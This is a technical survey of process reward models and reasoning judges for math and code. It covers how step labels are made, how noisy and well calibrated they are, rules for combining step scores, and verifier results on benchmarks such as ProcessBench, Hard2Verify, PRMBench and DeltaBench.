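*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels reasoning steps using sampled completions instead of human annotators. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Using a PRM trained on these labels to choose among the outputs of a version of Mistral-7B, a small language model, raised the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH.

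These labels measure the probability of success, not whether a step is correct. Suppose a fairly weak model has to find the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ ÷ 5 and writes the solution below. The success probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply out 7¹⁰⁰ in full, then divide by 5. | Yes | 0.20 |
| 2. That takes too long. 7¹⁰⁰ = 49⁵⁰, and 49 leaves 4, so find the remainder of 4⁵⁰. | Yes | 0.90 |
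| 3. 4 and 1 leave the same remainder, so 4⁵⁰ leaves the same as 1⁵⁰. | No | 0.98 |
| 4. The remainder is 1. | Right answer | 1.00 |

The first step is valid, but 7¹⁰⁰ has 85 digits, and a weak model that tries to write them all out will usually make a mistake. The third step is false, because dividing 4 by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, while dividing 1 by 5 leaves 1. The error doesn't affect the answer here, since every even power of 4 leaves a remainder of 1. A grader of correctness should therefore score step 1 high and step 3 low, while a grader of success should do the opposite.

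Real models make mistakes that don't change the final answer too. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer.

### How noisy are sampled labels?

The standard error of a soft label is largest when the true chance of success is 0.5. It is then 0.125 with 16 completions and 0.18 with 8.

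Hard labels are cruder still. As with Guo and colleagues' partial images, a single success is enough for the label "good", so with eight completions, a prefix that gives each one only a 10% chance of success gets that label 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Sound steps can also be labeled as mistakes, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of steps. If a sound step leaves the model with a 30% chance of success, all eight completions fail about 6% of the time. Over five such steps, at least one is wrongly labeled a mistake about a quarter of the time.

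Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels. They were developing PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models and had found that sampled labels gave disappointing results. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label, then tested how well these located errors in *ProcessBench* and how well they chose among eight solutions:

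| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | *ProcessBench* F1 (out of 100) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A judge, Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Of the three PRMs, the one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the ranking reverses on best-of-8. We would expect roughly this result if sampled labels teach a PRM to predict success, because best-of-8 checks only the final answer. But the best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the three PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

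The clearest evidence comes from 259 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, each of which reaches the right answer through a wrong step. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also varied how many successes a step needed to count as good. Requiring just one of the eight worked best, and results got worse as the requirement rose. This lenient rule suits a grader of correctness because it would pass the valid first step in the example above 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), whereas a soft label would give that step only about 0.2. But it would also pass the false third step.

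To catch such cases, the team kept a solution only if the judge and the sampled labels agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered the same way, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, though there had been little difference before filtering.

### Cleaning the labels without a stronger judge

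In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to clean sampled labels without a stronger model. They first generated such labels for *ProcessBench*, where humans had marked the true location of each error. On problems that the completing model rarely solved, the sampled labels often placed the first error too early, because the model failed even from a correct prefix. With a strong completing model, they could also place it too late, because the model repaired the first mistake and failed only after further ones.

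Their remedy uses the model's success rate on the whole problem, which they call its self-confidence:

1. Generate many solutions to each problem, and keep the problems that the model usually solves.
2. Use the solutions with right answers as positive examples, without labelling their steps.
3. For the other solutions, sample eight completions per step and find the first step from which all eight fail.
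4. Label that step 0. Give the two steps before it a soft label, equal to their success rate divided by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. Label all earlier steps 1.

Dividing by the model's success rate on the problem adjusts for the model's ability. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time and six of eight completions from a prefix succeed, the prefix scores 0.75/0.80 = 0.94. The soft labels in step 4 allow for the possibility that the true error comes slightly before the sampled one.

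Skipping solutions that reach the right answer saves a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step. Ding and colleagues report that their method uses 6% of the computation of the ordinary one. With 101,000 examples from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the cleaning and the new labels raised the F1 on *ProcessBench* from 19.9 to 59.1, about as good as training on PRM800K. Much of the trouble with sampled labels is therefore fixable. However, the method can't detect a mistake that the model reliably repairs, because the success rate doesn't fall. It also accepts every step of a solution that reaches the right answer, so it would still pass step 3 in the example.

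Step labels for code can also be checked against unit tests, which reliably show whether the finished program works. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function in a program as a step and starts from sampled labels. It updates the PRM slightly on these labels, measures how well the PRM then predicts the test results of finished programs, and adjusts the labels to improve that prediction. The PRM was then used to choose among eight o4-mini programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This solved 80.9% of the 131 problems, compared with 79.4% for an outcome-trained reward model, a difference of about two problems.

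### Labels from judges and proof checkers

A judge can label steps directly, without completions, but its labels depend heavily on the instructions. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B label solutions to questions in 14 subjects, including law and biology, and checked a sample by hand. They agreed with 83% of its "all correct" verdicts and 70% of its "contains an error" verdicts. They then removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt. Agreement on the solutions it had originally judged "all correct" fell from 83% to 7%. The sample covered only 30 questions, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. Since they removed both at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

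Some steps are also harder to label than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search for documents before answering, using labels from the open model QwQ-32B. It compares these labels with a stronger model's using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether the text added "new useful information". That question may be too vague to have a consistent answer that a PRM could learn.

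*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The trained PRM reads only ordinary text, so it doesn't need Lean when grading. The method comes closer than any other so far to measuring correctness without human labels, and it also covers open-ended proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Its weak point is probably the translation into Lean, since a faulty translation could make a sound step fail the check.

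### Scoring correctness and success separately

A grader can also give two scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built a model with one output for the correctness of the steps so far and another for the chance of success. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the correctness labels. The total score is

score = correctness + β × success

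where β sets the weight of the second part. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding method that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left.

In a preliminary test on PRMBench, which measures how well graders detect errors, a correctness model was better at finding early mistakes and a success model better at finding late ones. This makes sense because a model can still repair an early mistake, so the chance of success may barely fall, while a late mistake usually ruins the answer. The two-score model beat both throughout. When it chose among 128 to 512 solutions, its average accuracy was 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher than the correctness model's, depending on the language model. The gain is modest, but one network can produce both scores in a single pass, so the second score adds little computation.

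### How far can a score be trusted?

Lightman and colleagues had already noticed overconfidence in an uncorrected PRM. Their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive verdicts, so when they used it to label steps, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it as little as a 20% probability of being wrong.

According to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the method in *Know What You Don't Know* calibrates a PRM's estimates and uses them to choose how many complete solutions to sample for each problem. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance of at least one right answer. If the PRM estimates that each attempt has a 0.8 chance of being right, two attempts would be enough (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). But if the true chance is 0.4, two attempts produce a right answer only 64% of the time, and the developer needs six.

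A calibrated score can still be unreliable for a particular step. A score of 0.5 may mean that the PRM recognises the situation as a coin flip, or that it has no idea. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduced BetaPRM in May 2026 to separate the two. For each prefix, it predicts a success chance μ and a concentration κ, which says how firmly to believe μ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a spread of possible success chances between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

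σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

For a score of 0.8, a concentration of 4 gives a spread of 0.18, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.04.

An ordinary PRM learns to match the ratio K/N, where K of the N completions succeeded. BetaPRM learns to give the observed count a high probability, which takes into account that K varies by chance. With α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ, its main loss is

loss = −log [ C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β) ]

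Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K of N items and B is the Beta function, a standard integral. For a prediction of 0.8 and 16 completions, the loss works out as follows:

| Completions that succeed | Loss at κ = 4 | Loss at κ = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 | 2.26 | 1.47 |
| 8 of 16 | 3.37 | 4.75 |

Confidence lowers the loss when the prediction is about right and raises it when the prediction is far off. The PRM therefore minimises the loss by giving high confidence only to the kinds of prefix it usually predicts well. A second, smaller term in the loss penalises a high κ when μ differs from K/N.

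The researchers tested BetaPRM on problems with pictures because the only public dataset they knew of with the raw counts contained such problems. In best-of-16, they ranked solutions by their average step score, minus a penalty for the share of steps with a large σ. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the base model. The new loss and the new selection rule may both have contributed to this gain, and the researchers also tuned the rule's two settings. BetaPRM was slightly better at finding wrong steps with two base models, equal with one and slightly worse with one, so the benefit probably comes mostly from knowing which scores to distrust.

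The spread can also guide the search for a solution. The method starts with four solutions and stops if the best one leads by more than the uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise it takes the most promising of the others, cuts it just before a step that looks bad or uncertain, and generates four new continuations from there. It can repeat this until it has 16 solutions. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher.

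For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty. This value is always largest when μ is 0.5, so it can't distinguish a known 50% chance from an unknown one. Accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons, and the search used more tokens in seven of them.

Calibrating the score or reporting its spread does not change what it measures. In the remainder problem, even a perfect BetaPRM would give the false third step a score of 0.98 with high confidence.

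### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so someone has to decide how to combine the step scores. Suppose one solution has a single doubtful step and another is mediocre throughout:

| | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Solution B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

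B wins by the minimum and the product, and A wins by the mean and the last score.

If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for this reason, although it slightly disadvantages long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and twenty have a product of 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids most of this problem, but it made little difference in their test, where it solved 77.6% of problems and the product solved 78.2%. The mean is riskier for checking a proof, because nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average 0.905.

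Success probabilities need a different rule, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out. Each one already accounts for the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same doubts repeatedly. The steps in the solution to the remainder problem have success probabilities of 0.20, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00. Their product is 0.18 and their minimum is 0.20, but the answer is certainly right, which only the last score reflects. In an unfinished solution, the latest score is likewise the forecast, and the earlier ones are out of date.

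The experiments support this only partly. For a PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, the last score gave 65.4% in best-of-8, the minimum 64.9% and the product 64.3%. For their PRM trained on human labels, the minimum was best, at 65.6%, and the last score worst, at 64.7%. But three other PRMs trained on sampled labels did slightly worse with the last score than with the product. Most of these differences are under a percentage point, so choosing the right rule seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

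One reason may be that the rules often use the same step's score. In four of the open PRMs that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in over 40% of solutions. For those solutions, the minimum and the last score are the same, and the PRM is mostly scoring the answer rather than the reasoning it is supposed to check.

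## How well do per-step verifiers find errors in reasoning?

How well per-step verifiers find errors depends heavily on which model wrote the solution. One of the best process reward models (PRMs) has an F1 of 78.3 out of 100 on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions come from open models of 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same PRM on solutions that GPT-5 and two other leading models of 2025 wrote for Olympiad problems, and it scored only 37.3.

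### *ProcessBench* scores by difficulty

*ProcessBench*, which asks for the first wrong step if there is one, has problems ranging from grade-school questions (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The scores from 2024 are now history, but they show how performance changes with difficulty:

| | Tested | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
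|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with *Math-Shepherd*'s labels | 2024 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM with human labels (PRM800K) | 2024 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 2024 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 2026 | 81.8 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 70.5 |

Trained verifiers seem to have improved little since early 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found it the strongest process reward model overall in its comparison, although the paper's own method did better on MATH. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) also treats the 7-billion-parameter version as the state of the art. The score of 78.3 belongs to the 72-billion-parameter version.

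Most of these process reward models (PRMs) came out after prompted reasoning models had already achieved higher scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 11 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, while the PRM trained on human labels scored 24 points lower. Zheng and colleagues attribute the prompted models' advantage to thinking before giving a verdict, whereas a PRM returns its score immediately. General models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the best of them could probably now score well above o1-mini's 87.9.

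*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports how often three open 2026 models flag *ProcessBench* solutions as faulty, but not whether they locate the error. With reasoning off, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 90.8% of faulty solutions and 18.5% of correct ones. Its F1 would be 86 if it also located the error in every faulty solution it flagged. With reasoning on, it flagged only 6.3% of correct solutions. Ministral-3-14B flagged 96.9% of faulty solutions but also 69.1% of correct ones, so its F1 could be at most 47.

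Some of the decline on harder problems may come from the labels. The first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in 67% of the benchmark's faulty GSM8K solutions, but in only 48% of its faulty Omni-MATH solutions. The remaining faulty Omni-MATH solutions needed a fourth or fifth annotator.

### Solutions by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* uses 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most ask for a proof, so a verifier can't rely on recognising the right answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Annotators, most with graduate training, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a claim without enough justification.

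The table gives F1 for finding the first error, as in *ProcessBench*, and for judging every step, where F1 combines the accuracy on correct and wrong steps:

| | First error | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 18.4 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer general models would probably score higher. Still, the older verifiers' scores dropped sharply from *ProcessBench*, where Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0.

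Pandit and colleagues say the PRMs are significantly worse than random guessing at finding the first error. That seems too harsh, because their definition of guessing assumes 50% accuracy on both faulty and correct solutions. The solutions average about nine steps, so someone who guessed which step had the first error would be right much less than half the time.

Weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only 10% of wrong ones. Many of the missed errors were gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a 36-billion-parameter open model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

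Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B, whose F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share.

Verifiers' scores also depend on how the prompt words the task. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first error with asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first one marked wrong. Asking about every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the 36-billion-parameter model's from 45.2 to 33.6. A developer should therefore try both prompts with the verifier they plan to use.

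Pandit and colleagues also found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were right more often when judging their own steps than when writing them. The researchers take this as a sign that checking a solution is easier than producing one. But a verifier that passes every step would be right exactly as often as the steps are correct, so the result shows only that these models judged their steps better than such a verifier would.

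### Errors in code

Tests outside mathematics are less developed. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBPP_Process, a collection of 1,499 examples based on a set of basic Python problems. Several models wrote reasoning paths for each problem, and GPT-4o marked the first wrong step.

One method of training process reward models (PRMs) requires fewer sampled completions. It finds the largest drop in a PRM's scores, treats that step as the likely first error, and samples completions only from just before and just after it. On the benchmark, PRMs trained this way often judged steps better than outcome-trained reward models did, especially in code.

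The labels limit how well *ProcessBench* can measure strong verifiers. *ProcessBench* filtered its labels for reliability, but some are probably wrong. GPT-4o's F1 on the benchmark is only 61.9, and a better verifier would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with a label.

### A moved threshold or better discrimination?

If a verifier starts raising fewer false alarms, it may have become better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, or it may just have become less willing to flag anything. Signal-detection theory separates the two possibilities:

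d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a probability into the matching point on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the verifier is better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones. A higher c means its threshold is more lenient, so it flags fewer solutions of both kinds.

In August 2026, Mazaheri and Mazaheri used these measures to study verifiers that had just finished another task. They took 929 error-free and 929 faulty solutions from *ProcessBench*, but used only 465 of the error-free ones in the tests with earlier context. In those tests, the model's context contained a complete exchange before it checked a solution. In that exchange, the model had audited a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. In the control condition, the context contained an exchange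 of the same length about something other than auditing.

With the main wording of the instructions, the earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms compared with the control, by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B and 8.8 for Ministral-3-14B. False alarms fell for all three models with each of the five wordings tested.

The change was mostly in the threshold. Compared with having no earlier context, Ministral's rates and the values they imply were:

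| | Faulty solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier context | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| After an audit and repair | 95.7% | 62.6% | 1.40 | −1.02 |

In all 15 combinations, c rose, and the rise was statistically significant in 13. The change in d′ was never significant, but discrimination may still have improved slightly, because d′ rose in 13 combinations and the test for it was only half as sensitive as the test for c.

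Leniency can improve a verifier that is too strict. One researcher checked 50 of Ministral's original false alarms by hand and found that 41 were simply wrong. In one of them, the model flagged a calculation even though its own output said the calculation was correct. For Qwen3.6-35B, leniency lowered the false alarm rate by 3.5 points but raised the share of faulty solutions it missed by 1.6 points. With equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, that is an improvement only if a missed error is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

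The shift shrank to 1.3 and 1.1 points when the two Qwen models could reason before answering, because there were fewer false alarms to remove. The shift may not occur in every verifier. The researchers excluded two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates hardly changed with instructions to be strict or lenient, and one of these shifted in the opposite direction.

A verifier that checks many solutions in one conversation may apply a different standard after its first repair, and a developer could then mistake a falling false-alarm rate for progress. A developer who wants a constant threshold can start each check in a fresh context.

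### Why do PRMs find late errors more easily?

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how well verifiers detect different kinds of error. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce mistakes such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular arguments. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

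Process reward models (PRMs), including *Math-Shepherd*'s, caught a larger share of wrong steps the later those steps came, while the proprietary general models caught about the same share throughout. The PRMs' weakness on early steps is a problem for early grading, because a search that abandons bad solutions quickly has to rely on the scores of the first few steps. In *ProcessBench*, a large proportion of the first errors in GSM8K and MATH solutions fall within the first four steps.

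One reason PRMs do worse on early steps may be that they receive only the text so far. There is little to compare an early step with, while a late step may visibly contradict an earlier result. A prompted judge usually receives the whole solution, including whatever follows from an early mistake, which would explain why its accuracy doesn't depend on where the error occurs.

The training labels probably matter too, because sampled labels penalize early mistakes less when the model can still repair them. This fits the results of Chen, He and colleagues on the same benchmark, where a success model was worse than a correctness model at finding early mistakes but better at finding late ones. Both models read the same prefixes, so context alone can't explain the difference.

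Labels based on correctness could also create a position effect. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, late steps in the training data are labeled wrong more often than early ones. A PRM could then learn to give late steps lower scores regardless of their content. This would shift its threshold without making it better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

The position result can't rule this out, because it counts only how many wrong steps the PRMs caught. Suppose a PRM flags 30% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones early in a solution. If its threshold then shifts so that it flags 50% of wrong steps later on, but its ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones (d′) stays the same, it will also flag 13% of correct steps. Its accuracy on wrong steps would rise by 20 points from the threshold shift alone. Measuring false alarms at each position would show whether the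 PRMs get better at telling the two apart or just flag more steps.

The threshold is a problem for some PRMs in this benchmark. ReasonEval-7B passed 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM had the opposite bias, passing 30.1% of correct steps and catching 79.7% of wrong ones.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

Song and colleagues also compared how well seven PRMs find wrong steps and how well they choose the best of eight solutions. The PRMs' step scores varied much more than their best-of-8 accuracies, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 0.8 points. The rank correlation between the two was −0.05, practically zero. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM had the lowest step score, 47.0, but chose a correct final answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest step score, 65.5.

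Seven PRMs are too few to show that the two skills are unrelated. With so small a sample, the standard error of a rank association is about 0.3, so a moderate positive relationship could easily go unnoticed. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports best-of-8 results for five PRMs that Zheng and colleagues had tested on *ProcessBench*:

| | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
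| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 60.0% |
| *Math-Shepherd*-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |

Here the PRMs with higher F1 scores tend to choose slightly better answers. But a 30-point difference in F1 corresponds to a difference of less than one point in best-of-8 score, which is within the variation between runs. The PRMs had room to do better, because at least one of the eight solutions was right for 69.1% of problems. So finding errors and choosing answers may be related skills, but best-of-8 is a very insensitive test of how well a PRM finds errors.

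In an extreme case, a verifier could do well at only one of the tasks. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem contain a wrong step, but three still reach the right answer. A verifier that detects errors perfectly rejects all eight. If it reports nothing else, it has to pick a solution at random, which gives a right answer 37.5% of the time.

Another verifier judges final answers correctly but does not check the steps. It always succeeds in best-of-8. On *ProcessBench*, it would pass the three flawed solutions with right answers and reject the other five without locating their first errors.

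A process reward model (PRM) that gives every step a high score can still pick good solutions if it scores them slightly higher than worse ones. But it can find an error only if its score falls below the threshold for flagging errors at the step where the error occurs. Developers should therefore test a verifier on the task it will perform.

### Training without step labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, trains a PRM without human step labels or known final answers. It starts with a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and uses the probabilities that the model gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. The score for a possible first error is the probability of a minus at that step, multiplied by the probabilities of a plus at all the steps before it. (The method adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

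For example, suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 after three steps. The possible verdicts then score:

- **First error at step 1:** 0.1
- **First error at step 2:** 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- **First error at step 3:** 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38
- **No error:** 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.16

Step 3 wins narrowly. Used alone, this procedure is an ordinary judge. The method improves on it by putting about 13 solutions with proposed verdicts into one context, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM with reinforcement learning to propose verdicts that get a high joint score. After training, the PRM grades each solution separately.

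Under joint scoring, a batch can also score highly if every solution gets the same verdict, such as "no error". To counter this, the researchers subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the verdicts in a batch are "first step" or "no error".

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as a judge, untrained | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
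| PRM with human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The unsupervised PRM closes about 60% of the average gap between the untrained judge and the PRM with human labels. It comes closest to the PRM with human labels on Omni-MATH, where it trails by 4.5 points. The comparison is approximate because the PRM with human labels started from a smaller model that specialised in mathematics. The unsupervised PRM's average F1 of 48.4 is well below the 70.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may lag behind the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

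Another method gets closer by using a stronger model to make the labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 when Qwen3-32B checked each solution once. With a 14-billion-parameter model making the labels, voting still raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

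Step-by-step voting also agreed with human labels more often than a single check did, 89% of the time versus 76%, on 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves. Voting hardly helped gpt-oss-20B on *Hard2Verify*, perhaps because a verifier repeats more of its mistakes across attempts when it checks solutions from frontier models.

Showing the verifier the correct final answer produced a slightly worse process reward model (PRM) than voting did, with an F1 of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the verifier focused less on the steps when it had the answer. It tended to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong.

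Automatically generated labels can therefore train a PRM that beats the 2024 PRM trained on PRM800K, but human labels are still needed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found that a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on *ProcessBench*, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

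## Can judges follow long reasoning that corrects itself?

Judges still have trouble following long reasoning that corrects itself. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could find the faulty sections in 1,226 long traces. The model flagged 62.5% of the sections that human annotators had marked, but also 39% of the sections they had not marked.

The traces of reasoning models are very different from the solutions in *ProcessBench*. On problems from AIME 2026, traces from the open model nemotron-3-super averaged 13,000 tokens and about 150 steps. A model may abandon an approach or go back to correct a mistake, so a wrong step no longer makes the whole solution wrong.

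Suppose a model has to count the divisors of 360. The success probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct, if nothing after an error counts? | Correct, if repairs count? | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| 2. Multiply the exponents: 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 divisors. | No | No | 0.80 |
| 3. So the divisors form three pairs. | No | No | 0.75 |
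| 4. But 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all divide 360. An exponent can also be 0, so add 1 to each one first. | No | Yes | 0.98 |
| 5. 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. | No | Yes | 1.00 |

A per-step verifier that learned the first rule should give a low score to everything from step 2 onwards, including the right answer. An estimate of the success probability barely falls, because the model will probably correct its mistake. A judge given the whole trace reads the correction before it grades step 2. It should list steps 2 and 3 if asked where the errors are, and accept the solution if asked whether the answer is right.

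*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the second rule, under which a step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as right. The paper also tested older PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made an error and repaired it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. The acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork's PRM and from 79% to 27% for *Math-Shepherd*'s.

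*Math-Shepherd*'s result is surprising because its labels measure the chance of success, and a repaired error should hardly lower that chance. The unfamiliar style of the text is probably a bigger problem for that PRM than how its labels are defined.

A grader that marks later steps as wrong because they build on an error can spread its own mistakes. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 44% of an error-finding system's false alarms were errors it had carried forward. In some traces, one wrongly flagged early statement led to a long run of further flags.

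### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,400 tokens, and the longest has 13,200. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with graduate training marked whether each section was correct and whether it was useful. The annotators found that 27% of the reasoning was redundant and that about two thirds of the models' attempts to reflect on their work did not help.

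The grader has to name all the faulty sections, not just the first. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of faulty sections flagged), averaged over traces:

| | Tested | DeltaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2025 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2025 | 40.8 |
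| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 47.2 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120B, after discussion | 2026 | 47.9 |

The early reasoning models did badly. o1-mini had beaten GPT-4o by 26 points on *ProcessBench*, but here it trailed by 11. DeepSeek-R1 was also 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models.

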